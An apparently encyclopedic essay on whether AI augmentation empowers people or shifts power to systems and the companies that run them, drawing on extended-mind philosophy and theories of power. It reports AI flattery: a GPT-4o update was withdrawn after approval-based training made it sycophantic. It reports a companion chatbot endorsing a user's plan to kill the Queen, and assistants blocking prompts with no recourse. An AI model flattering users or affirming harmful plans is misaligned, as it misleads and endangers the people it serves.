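# Human augmentation by AI and the balance of power between people and machines

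## What it means to augment a person with AI

Human augmentation is the use of technology to improve a person's ability to decide or act. Writing, spectacles and pocket calculators augment people. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does too, through chat assistants, ranked social media feeds, wearable devices and, for a few dozen trial patients, brain implants. Researchers disagree about whether this will give augmented people more power or shift power to the machines or the companies that run them.

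On an ordinary day, a woman might read the news over breakfast on a social media site where software has selected and ordered the posts. At her desk, she asks a chat assistant for a letter to her landlord about a rent increase, changes two sentences and sends it. In a meeting that afternoon, her glasses display text suggesting that she ask a quiet colleague for his view, and she does. She did all of this voluntarily, but software selected the news she read, most of the words in her letter and when she spoke in the meeting, which raises the question of whether she or the software was in control.

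### The cyborg and the early plans for partnership

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, after the Greek word for a steersman, and "cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism". In *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of linking brains to computers, MacKellar quotes the theologian Scott Midson, who asks whether humans are still the steersmen of such technologies. MacKellar thinks an implant that improved memory or intelligence would give a person more abilities but not necessarily more free will.

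The word cyborg comes from *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960), an article that proposed adapting the astronaut's body to space instead of taking an earthly environment along. Their cyborg is an organism with added outside components that extend its self-regulation and work without its conscious attention. In one example, a sensor reads blood pressure, the system compares the reading with a reference value, and the difference controls the release of a drug. A suitable pump already existed, and researchers had implanted it under the skin of rats. Clynes and Kline wrote that an astronaut who has to keep checking and adjusting equipment merely to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine", whereas automatic regulation would leave him "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

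But someone has to set the control loop's reference value. For blood pressure, the astronaut and his doctors would presumably agree on one. An astronaut in a psychotic episode, however, may deny that anything is wrong and refuse medication, so Clynes and Kline recommended that ground staff or a crewmate be able to trigger the drug remotely. For extreme pain, they wanted the astronaut himself to be able to choose unconsciousness. Similar equipment could therefore carry out the astronaut's will or override it, and the definition of a cyborg allows both.

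The woman with the glasses is not a cyborg by that strict definition, because her devices don't alter her bodily functions, but work through what she sees and reads. The feed comes closest to meeting it. Without any effort on her part, the feed records what she lingers on and adjusts what she sees next towards a target the company has chosen.

Partnership through a screen and a keyboard, the kind she has with her assistant, goes back to the same years. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) began with a small study of himself. He tracked his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. His choice of what to attempt also depended, to an embarrassing extent, on what was clerically feasible. He admitted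 that one subject, who was also the investigator, is thin evidence, but the observation supports a serious argument for augmentation. If clerical work limits which problems a person can take on, then a machine that does this work widens her choice of goals as well as speeding her up.

Licklider's remedy was a close coupling of person and computer. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He did not promise that this division of labour would last, and wrote that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years". He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he treated the partnership as an interim of perhaps 15 years, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

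He also observed that in some large computer-centred control systems, the human operators already did mainly the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He borrowed the name "humanly extended machines" for such systems and said they were not symbiotic. Even in a true partnership, he expected the contributions of person and computer to blend until nobody could neatly separate them, for instance when both produce relevant precedents and the computer then suggests the course of action that the person's intuition already favoured. This makes it hard to tell who is in charge from a single decision.

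Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) turned the idea into a research programme. He defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for her needs, and find solutions. He gave the example of an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer that he called a "clerk". The architect controls the design and sketches a building into a hillside, while the clerk redraws the view, looks up catalogue data and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

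In Engelbart's account, augmentation raises the intelligence of a whole system, made up of a person and the language, artefacts and methods in which that person is trained. He explicitly did not aim to raise anyone's native intelligence. The system's work stays "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will". People exercise that will through what he called the executive capability, the mixture of habit, strategy and intuition they use to call on each step of a task at the right moment. His example was writing a memo, which involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. For a short memo, the writer can do the first three steps mentally, while equipment helps with the other two.

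The woman's letter differs from that memo because the assistant did the composing and much of the planning. She kept the executive role in the sense that she asked for the letter, looked it over and sent it. Engelbart could assume that a person would fill this role because no computer in 1962 could have done so. Neither he nor Licklider had much need to answer whether asking and approving amount to control when a machine does nearly everything in between.

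### Enhancement, augmentation and the calculator

Engelbart's decision to leave native intelligence unchanged corresponds to a distinction that philosophers have since drawn more carefully. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) defines human enhancement as a technological intervention that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what counts as normal, gives the person a capability that people normally lack, or does both. A pure therapy does neither, since it only restores or maintains health.

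Therapy and enhancement overlap. A COVID-19 vaccine protects health by conferring an immunity that is not part of the normal human condition. A brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands for a computer, is meant to let a paralysed patient use a computer again. It does this by giving the patient an ability that healthy people do not have, controlling an external device by thought. Erler and Müller call such cases therapeutic enhancements.

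Erler and Müller use the calculator to illustrate the difference between an enhancement and a mere tool. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator gets the right product, but her mathematical ability stays the same because the device does the reasoning for her. An enhancement in the full sense would change her own functioning. Since much of what AI does for people resembles what the calculator does, they add a broader category, intellectual augmentation, which covers any improvement in decision-making or mental performance, whether or not the person's own functioning changes. A headset that stimulated the brain to sharpen attention would count, and so would one that helped indirectly by alerting the wearer when her attention wandered.

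A rough test of whether a device augments a person or is only a tool is to take it away and see what she can still do. If she multiplies no better without her calculator than she did before she owned it, the calculator was a tool. By this test, an AI assistant that drafts her letters is also a tool, unless reading its drafts has taught her to write better. The test is open to dispute. According to the extended mind thesis, an outside resource can be part of a person's mind if it plays the role an inner process would play, so taking the calculator away might itself remove part of her mathematical ability.

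The distinction between enhancement and mere augmentation matters for power because people keep a skill they have acquired when their subscription lapses, but lose one that a service exercises for them. Erler and Müller point out that a company could also program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit its own interests or those of its business partners. Yet they do not conclude that enhancement is safer. They think mere augmentation is more open to the charge that it lets people's own abilities waste away, while enhancement is more likely to threaten cognitive liberty, the freedom from unwanted interference with one's own neural processes. An implant may threaten cognitive liberty and also leave a person dependent on a company, since it can alter the person's functioning and still need repairs and software from its maker.

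### How AI now reaches individual thinking

An AI add-on is an AI system that a person uses continually while thinking or choosing. Among add-ons, chat assistants have the best recent usage counts. OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to company statements compiled in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). More than 100 million people pay for it through consumer or business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Anthropic, a competitor, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026.

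These are the companies' own numbers, and a weekly user may have asked only one question. Changes in how the same people use assistants over time are a better indication of how far assistants have entered their thinking. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which uses aggregated data from individual plans, reports that people come to use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding.

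Social media feeds had an audience of this size much earlier, though Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users and ChatGPT took less than four, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. A feed also differs from an assistant in that the user doesn't have to ask for anything. When she opens the app, she sees posts that software has ordered by its estimate of how likely she is to respond to them.

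In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which stay on all the time and act without a prompt. A dot with access to a user's email and calendar flags changes she may have missed. It can also browse websites on its own remote computer and make purchases, although Mediasat notes that the user confirms every payment. Licklider wrote that in the older man-machine systems the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion of success. A dot takes over part of the initiative. Employees may not even get to decide whether to have one, since dots are on by default in the enterprise version of ChatGPT.

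Far fewer people use smart glasses, and the most ambitious uses for them are still proposals. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) describes designs for glasses that overlay advice on what the wearer sees. In one design, diplomats who have opted in see how speaking time is divided during a negotiation, prompts to invite another delegation's perspective, and neutral summaries of each side's position. In another, a floating calendar highlights weeks of rest, and the wearer must confirm before overriding them. Piumsomboon wants users to be able to endorse, contest and override all such help, because he expects that apparently helpful assistance can otherwise gradually lead to over-reliance and covert persuasion. But users have little time to examine a prompt that arrives in the middle of a conversation.

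Implants have the fewest users, a few dozen trial patients. They are mostly meant to restore movement or speech to people with paralysis, so for now they count as therapeutic enhancements.

Assistants also differ from Engelbart's clerk in how they come to behave as they do. A developer first trains a language model to predict text. People then compare alternative replies and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these judgements to build a second model that predicts human preference, and adjusts the assistant until its replies score well. The developer may also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ordinary users. Approval is a reasonable signal because people tend to like clear and correct answers, but they also like agreement and praise, and they often cannot check whether an answer is true. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because the model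 had become flattering, and it later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs votes may have contributed. This kind of training favours replies that users approve of, which usually but not always serve them well.

### Two rival claims

On one view, augmentation keeps people in charge. The person chooses the goal, the machine does the work, and the person judges the result and can reject it. Licklider and Engelbart planned for this arrangement. It would give people more power by letting them pursue aims that were previously out of reach. For example, a woman who would never have found the time to write to her landlord could do so with a machine's help.

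The rival view is that augmentation moves control away from the person being augmented. The person keeps the recognised right to decide, but their decisions depend more and more on facts, wording and timing chosen by software. Control might pass to the AI system, if people approve its output without being able to judge it, or to the company that trains the system, sets its price and can switch it off. Evidence for one of these shifts is not necessarily evidence for the other, because being unable to check a system's output is a different problem from being unable to leave the company that provides it.

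Both sides can accept that augmented people get more done. They disagree about whether someone who mostly approves still controls what happens or, in Piumsomboon's terms, whether people can have the benefits of delegation without losing authorship. Much of this can be tested by observing whether people notice when an assistant is wrong, whether they would stand by their choices after reflection, and how badly they would manage without the service. The answer can vary within a person's day, so the woman may have firm control over her letter but hardly any over her news.

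## Whether an AI assistant becomes part of its user's mind

The extended mind thesis allows that an AI assistant could become part of its user's mind, as her memory is. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in the 1990s, with a paper notebook as their main example. If an assistant did become part of its user's mind, asking whether she or the assistant is in control of what she does would make little more sense than asking whether she or her memory is.

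### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fitting falling shapes into slots can rotate a shape in her head or press a button that rotates it on the screen. It cites measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. Players also press the button to work out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work would clearly count as part of her thinking. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside her skull. Treating that difference as decisive would assume what is in dispute.

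They generalized from the case to what philosophers now call the parity principle. If a part of the world does something that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part is part of the thinking.

This covers processes such as rotating a shape, but a person's beliefs might still all be in the brain. To argue that beliefs can also extend beyond the brain, Clark and Chalmers compared two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it, just as people believe many things they are not thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the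 notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

Saying that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook would add an extra step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. The risk of losing the address doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since a thief could take Otto's notebook and a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain.

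Clark and Chalmers did not think that everything a person looks up is already among her beliefs. They picked out four features of Otto's case:

- **Constant availability.** Where the notebook could be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds there as a matter of course.
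- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memory.

### Objections to the argument

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a process is different from being part of it. A lamp needs a power station to stay lit, but the power station is not part of the lamp. Likewise, Otto's notebook could constantly affect his thinking without being part of it. They also argue that ink marks have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them, whereas thoughts have meaning without any such agreement.

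Clark replies that the notebook, like a single brain cell, can be part of a system that thinks without thinking by itself. He asks whether Otto and the notebook together form such a system. This answers the charge of a simple fallacy, but a lot then depends on which connections make something part of a thinking system. Clark and Chalmers took their conditions from Otto's case rather than from a general theory of thinking, so a critic who rejects the case has little reason to accept the conditions.

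Another philosopher, Robert Rupert, appeals to the psychology of memory. People remember words they have produced better than words they have only read, and old associations interfere with new ones. Notebooks show neither effect. Rupert concludes that human memory and notebooks are too different for one science to cover both, and that thinking is better described as embedded, meaning that it relies heavily on its surroundings without extending into them.

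Clark and Chalmers imagined that Inga has a friend, Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Lucy retrieves the address less efficiently than Inga does, but she clearly believes it, so two people can hold the same belief even when the mechanisms behind it differ considerably. Later defenders of the thesis stopped requiring that the outside resource resemble anything in the brain. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives their example of actors at the Globe Theatre, who kept an enormous number of parts in mind with the help of props, stage positions and plot diagrams. These aids were nothing like biological memory, but without them the task would have been nearly impossible.

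Some uses of AI simply do a task for us, as a calculator does, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold call these outsourcing in *AI Extenders* (2019). Someone who sends a whole novel to a translation program and collects the result has outsourced the work. But someone who knows a little of both languages can work through the text with the program, letting it translate the easy passages, translating those it tends to get wrong herself, and correcting translations that make no sense. The result can be better than either would produce alone, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold say the program then extends her.

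They define a cognitive extender as an outside element, coupled to a person, that enables or improves her thinking and whose whole benefit disappears when it is absent. She may lose more than the benefit if her own skills have declined in the meantime. An AI extender is one that uses AI. The loss when the calculator was removed seemed earlier to show that it was only a tool, but this definition makes the same loss part of being an extender, so the loss can't settle which description is right. Someone who outsources all her translations to a program will also be stuck without it. On this account, outsourcing differs from extension in how closely the person and the program work together. The woman who asked for a letter to her landlord and changed two sentences was closer to outsourcing.

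### How a chat assistant compares with the notebook

Clark still defends the general idea. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he wrote that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. His claim is about people in general, so a particular assistant might still not count as part of its user's mind.

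Whether an assistant is a constant part of someone's life depends on the user. Some people consult one about almost everything they write, while someone who asks it one question a week is not like Otto. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their criteria, unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description now fits many users of assistants. Access is also easy if the phone has a connection and the account is still open. An occasional outage wouldn't matter, since Otto can't read his notebook in the shower either, and Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps.

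Automatic endorsement is a more awkward condition. A user who checks each answer before accepting it is treating the assistant as an adviser. The assistant comes closest to being part of her mind when she accepts whatever it produces, as Otto does with his notebook, but she is then least likely to catch its mistakes. Otto's trust is easier to defend because he wrote the entries himself.

The assistant differs most from Otto's notebook in past endorsement. The museum's address was in the notebook before Otto looked, but an assistant composes its answer when the user asks, so she can't have accepted it beforehand. Notes that she wrote herself and stored with the assistant could meet this condition. If past endorsement is necessary, most of what an assistant can tell her is not among her beliefs until she has read and accepted it.

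But the four conditions concern belief, and an assistant may qualify more easily as part of the user's mind if it is treated as part of a process, like the button in Tetris. A writer who asks for a paragraph, sees that it doesn't fit, changes her request and tries again is using the assistant to work out what she wants to say. The assistant could be part of her thinking even if she believed none of its answers beforehand.

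Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model can itself be extended. They connected one of OpenAI's models to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. For each question, an app searched the database for the passages closest in meaning and passed them to the model along with the question. They called the result Digital Andy. Like Otto, it draws on an outside store, but they concluded that it is not an extended system. Two problems they raised also apply to human users.

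One problem is that the database was partly redundant. When asked who Otto was with the database disconnected, the model commented on the Germanic origin of the name. But when told to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly, still without the database. The model evidently held some of this information already, whereas Otto presumably has no usable memory of the museum's address. A woman who could have written the letter herself is also unlike Otto, because the assistant mainly saved her time.

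The other problem is agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's searches were started by the app rather than the model. By this standard, the woman's assistant is more plausibly part of her mind than her glasses or her news feed, because she asked for the letter but not for the glasses' prompts or the feed's posts. Hernández-Orallo and Vold likewise say that an extender must lack autonomy, and that otherwise the arrangement is a collaboration. So an assistant that starts tasks on its own, as OpenAI's dots do, becomes a less plausible part of its user's mind even as she relies on it more.

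Osler doubts that there is a sharp point at which a resource becomes part of someone's mind. She thinks integration comes in degrees and depends on factors including how much information flows between person and resource, how durable their connection is, how much the person trusts the resource and how personalised it is. On this view, a heavily used assistant is more integrated than a map of a city that someone is visiting for a few days. This seems the most sensible way to describe actual users, who differ enormously, but it leaves open how much integration is needed before tampering with an assistant counts as tampering with a person.

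### If the publisher rewrites the notebook

Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe new information if someone tampered with his notebook, but they gave no definite answer. Suppose the notebook's publisher can change its pages remotely, and one night changes 53rd Street to 51st. In the morning Otto looks up the museum's address and walks to the wrong street.

If constant availability, easy access and automatic endorsement are enough for belief, the publisher changed Otto's belief while he slept, without persuading him or even lying to him. To do the same to Inga, someone would have to operate on her brain. If past endorsement is also necessary, Otto lost a true belief overnight and gained a false one when he read the page. If the notebook was never part of his mind, he is the victim of a forged document. On all three accounts, he ends up on 51st Street because of the publisher,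 and he is unlikely to notice the change because he has no other record to compare with the notebook.

The publisher would have the same control even if it used it to help Otto. If the museum had moved and the publisher had corrected the address, Otto would arrive at the right place, but the publisher would still have determined where he went. It could have left the decision to him by marking the correction and asking him to accept it, which would have restored his past endorsement. A company could similarly announce changes to its assistant and let users refuse them. That would help less, because Otto can understand a changed address, but few users could tell from an announcement how a new model would change the answers they get.

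Changing an assistant is also harder to detect than changing a notebook. To change the notebook, the publisher has to alter a particular line, which Otto could in principle find if he had kept a copy. A company that retrains an assistant can shift the emphasis of answers to questions nobody has asked yet, so there is no original to compare them with. It can make this change for all its users at once, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o in 2026. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that the decision affected an estimated 800,000 users. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) treats the ability to generate content as a new challenge for accounts of extended thinking, and discusses an asymmetry of generative power as one of the risks.

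An assistant can also adapt to its user. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagine one that learns which word or intonation a person tends to use just before a compelling argument, then suggests it to help her produce more such arguments. A company could use the same knowledge to learn which suggestions she is likely to accept. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that systems that monitor people closely to improve their thinking could degenerate into surveillance and manipulation.

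An assistant can agree with its user, which a notebook can't. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who believed he was a trained assassin and spent weeks in December 2021 telling a companion chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called him "well trained" and treated his plan as viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler argues that chatbots can serve both as a tool for thinking and as something like another person who confirms what the user thinks. Users may take such a reply for a second opinion when it is largely their own opinion reworded. Chail's case is extreme, and one case can't show how often this happens or whether he would have stayed at home without the chatbot. But it shows that a chatbot can be closely involved in a person's thinking without giving them more control over it.

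### Who the other party is

If an assistant is part of its user's mind, the balance of power is between the user, assistant included, and whoever controls the assistant, rather than between person and machine. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold go further and say that nobody should interfere with an extended mind without permission, or remove part of it because the user can no longer afford it. They also think users should own whatever they create with tools that extend their minds. Autonomy's blog post *The ethics of extension* uses the extended mind thesis to question the place of large technology companies in people's lives.

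If an assistant is part of its user's mind, its mistakes are plausibly the user's too. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask who is responsible when a doctor whose mind is extended by a diagnostic system makes a wrong diagnosis. They expect manufacturers to hold users responsible, as software licences already do. Companies might even prefer to employ people extended by AI where the law forbids a fully automatic system. The doctor would then take the blame for decisions the software had largely made.

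Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) take the idea furthest in *AI as Part of Self*. They argue that safety has to come from designing person and AI to regulate each other, not from constraining AI as an external system. Otto's publisher, which can rewrite his notebook, is a problem for this view. However well Otto and the notebook work together, he still needs protection from the company, which is external to him even if the notebook isn't.

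Gutoreva and colleagues also propose two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled. The first is the mutual information between their decisions over repeated interactions, which is how much you can learn about one party's decisions from the other's. This measure is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of them is leading. It would be just as high if the woman had learned to do whatever the assistant suggests as if the assistant had learned to anticipate what she wants. The second measure is how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which comes closer to a test of control.

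Schneider (2024) pictures many people becoming nodes in a global network of AI services, rather than an AI assistant becoming part of one person's mind. She worries that services from separate companies could organise themselves into larger systems that nobody understands well. If she is right, an extended mind may not always have a person at its centre.

If the assistant is not part of the user's mind, it is an adviser, and people have long dealt with the problems advisers create. The user needs to know whether the advice is competent and whose interests it serves, and to be able to ignore it. Rules for advisers typically cover disclosure and conflicts of interest, which are easier to write into law than a right not to have one's extended mind altered. On this view, the assistant itself, and not only the company behind it, could also have power over the user.

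The choice between these views affects what we call the wrong done to Otto and who should answer for it, but not how easily the publisher can send him to 51st Street. That depends on whether he could notice the change, refuse it, and find the museum another way. The same is true of someone who uses an AI assistant, and we can investigate these three conditions without first deciding where her mind ends.

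## What it would mean for a machine to have power over a person

A driver with a navigation app can find her way across a city she has never visited. Philosophers call this kind of ability *power to*. She also follows the app's directions, which raises the question of whether it has *power over* her. One party has power over another if it can get them to do what they would not otherwise do. The app could give her a new ability and have power over her at the same time.

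In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) treats the power to do things as easier to judge than power over people. He holds that giving people more power to do harmless things is simply good, and that the remaining questions are how to avoid empowering harm and how to share the benefits fairly. He thinks AI has mostly empowered people who were already well off, though language models could help those who can't afford professional advice. Power over people is more contentious, partly because theorists define it differently, and the same device can have it under one definition but not another.

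### Decisions, agendas and wants

According to the standard definition, from political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts the traffic down another street does have power over them. By the same definition, a navigation app has power over a driver when it gets her to take a side street she would not otherwise have taken, but not when it recommends her usual road.

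Dahl measured power as a difference between two probabilities. If a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.98. If 10 per cent of drivers would take a side street unprompted and 80 per cent take it when an app suggests it, the app's power over that choice is 0.7. We would compare what a user of a ranked feed reads with what she would have read if the feed were ordered differently, and the decision a user of a chat adviser makes with the one she would have made without its advice.

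This measure treats good advice and manipulation alike. A driver who avoids a flooded road because of the app has also done something she wouldn't otherwise have done. Lazar accepts this and counts sharing evidence with someone as a way of exercising power over them. So the fact that an assistant has power over its user is not by itself an objection to the assistant.

Lazar also asks how much of a person's life the power covers and how many people are subject to it. A navigation app may determine nearly every turn a driver makes, but it affects little else. A chat adviser can influence a user's letters, purchases and view of a quarrel with her sister. A feed might change each user's opinions only slightly, but in an evenly divided electorate, moving every voter by a fraction of a per cent could change who wins.

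In a study of New Haven, Robert Dahl looked at who got their way in open disputes and concluded that no single elite ruled the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes counted these as two dimensions of power and added a third, shaping what others want so that no dispute arises. He called this "the supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013).

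People who disagree with an AI tool can usually overrule it. A driver can ignore the route a navigation app suggests, and a reader can close a recommended feed. The exception is when a chat assistant refuses a request. Lazar notes that developers apply ambiguous terms of service automatically, and that users whose prompts are blocked have no recourse.

Setting the agenda is much more common. A navigation app shows perhaps three routes, and the driver chooses among them. A feed's whole function is to choose what the user sees, and she is unlikely to notice that a post is missing if she has never heard of it. An assistant may offer a tenant a polite letter and a firm one without mentioning the tenants' association, which she may not think of herself.

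It is harder to show that add-ons shape what people want. A driver who always gets the fastest route might stop caring about the pleasant one, and a feed might make its user more interested in whatever it shows her. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and Lukes's critics have long asked how an observer could tell genuine agreement from agreement that power has produced. The political scientist James Scott argued that slaves and serfs often only pretended to accept their position, and resisted in private. Someone scrolling alone is less likely to be pretending, because she has nobody to pretend to. An experiment could randomly assign people different feeds and compare what they want afterwards. This could show that a feed had changed their wants, but showing that the change was against their interests would take a further argument.

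### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has the capacity to interfere in their affairs arbitrarily. He calls the opposite condition domination, which can exist even if nobody uses that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with a well-meaning slave owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone. They are better off than a cruel owner's slaves but still not free, because he could start whipping them whenever he liked. A slave who learned to keep him in a good mood would suffer less interference but be no freer.

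On this account, a navigation company would have some power over drivers if it could send them past shops that paid it, even if it never did so. Pettit counts both removing someone's options and misrepresenting them as interference. Drivers' exposure is limited because they can see the road signs and try another app, though few would notice a two-minute detour. Users of a feed or a chat adviser are more exposed, because the company can change the ranking or the model without their knowing what they would otherwise have seen.

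Pettit does not object to all strong power. In one example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can then refuse her a drink, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A user could similarly tell a feed to hide gambling advertisements and to wait a day before acting on any change of mind. The feed would have real power over her during that day, but she would control that power through her earlier instructions.

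Critics say Pettit's definition makes domination too common. It would count a persuasive person who could talk a gullible one out of his savings, or a strong person who could beat up a weaker one, even if neither ever would. One reply, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), is to count only what someone could do without risking punishment. By that standard, how far a company dominates its users depends on the law and on whether anyone would find out, not on how decent its managers are.

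*Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea of freedom to algorithms and the companies behind them. It recommends giving users some "counter-control" and building supranational institutions that can hold companies to account. It also suggests that companies have a commercial reason to help, since customers often prefer more control over their data. This is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because Pettit thinks that only external checks reduce domination. A privacy setting that the company can remove is not an external check, though the threat of losing customers might be one if they could easily leave.

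### Whether power requires intentions

Dahl, Lukes and Pettit were writing mainly about people and their institutions. Dahl's measure doesn't depend on the intentions of whoever exercises power, so one could calculate it for a machine. He still limited power to relations among people, for the practical reason that these would be enough to handle. Others limit it to people on principle. *Studying Power*, from Who Rules America?, quotes Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of people to realise their own will even against resistance. An app with no will would have no power in Weber's sense, even if many drivers followed it.

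In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) distinguishes the power of any entity to cause effects from the power of an agent, which at its core is the capacity to obtain what one might want. A man who is robbed when he takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar has helped cause the robbery, but he hasn't exercised power over the thief, because he didn't want to be robbed. An undercover policeman who took out his wallet to catch the thief would have exercised power, although his action was the same.

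On Abizadeh's account, a person can have power without acting. A mafia boss has power when his henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out without a word from him. A social media company may have similar power over people who write whatever they think its ranking will promote. But whoever or whatever holds the power must be able to favour the outcome. If a feed makes its users angrier and neither the company nor the software can favour that result, Abizadeh's account implies that the feed has caused the anger without having power over anyone.

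Lazar sets a lower bar. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that applies rules somebody wrote is only a tool, and the power belongs to whoever put it in place. But if a system learned its behaviour and works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. It needn't be conscious or a moral agent. Lazar thinks ChatGPT and Claude are "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

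Domination may also be possible without an agent who dominates. In some warehouses, software assigns work and cuts the hours of workers who miss its targets, or dismisses them. The workers typically can't contest these decisions. The economist Yanis Varoufakis calls such systems "algo-bosses". If domination is wrong because it subjects people to power they can't contest, these workers seem to suffer that wrong whether or not the software wants anything. Pettit disagrees. Jaarte quotes him as saying that a dominating party "cannot just be a system or network or whatever", but argues that diffuse collections of people can dominate even when they don't amount to an agent.

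Pettit's followers would say that the warehouse's owners dominate the workers by means of the software. The view that the power belongs to the firm is convincing when the firm chose the targets and could change them tomorrow, but less convincing when it didn't choose the behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users, which nobody at the company is known to have wanted. The company could still end this unintended effect, and did so within days. By Lazar's test, its control was effective over a week but not over a single conversation. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download has less control, because it can't recall the copies.

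The firm behind an AI system usually holds the power that matters most, because it can change the system and a court can hold it responsible for what the system does. But if we look for power only where somebody has intentions, we will miss influence that nobody chose. Users need protection from that influence too, such as when a system flatters them though nobody designed it to.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

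A person can keep the right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole model how this happens between a boss and a human subordinate, and the same model can describe a person and an AI adviser.

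The person and the adviser face at least three options, which look identical at first. Some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. The person finds out what the options are worth with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e. Each learns either everything or nothing. There are then three possible outcomes:

- **The person is informed.** She picks the option she likes best, whatever the adviser proposes. This happens with probability E.
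- **Only the adviser is informed.** It proposes the option that it ranks highest, and she accepts, because she can expect this to be better than doing nothing. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, which is the adviser's real authority.
- **Neither is informed.** Nothing is done. This happens with probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

Suppose a woman checks 20 per cent of cases thoroughly enough to know the best option, and her adviser has an answer in 95 per cent. The adviser's real authority is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. She decides only 20 per cent of cases herself, even though she has the right to reject every proposal, and in the remaining 4 per cent nothing happens. If she checked half the cases instead, the adviser's share would fall to 47.5 per cent.

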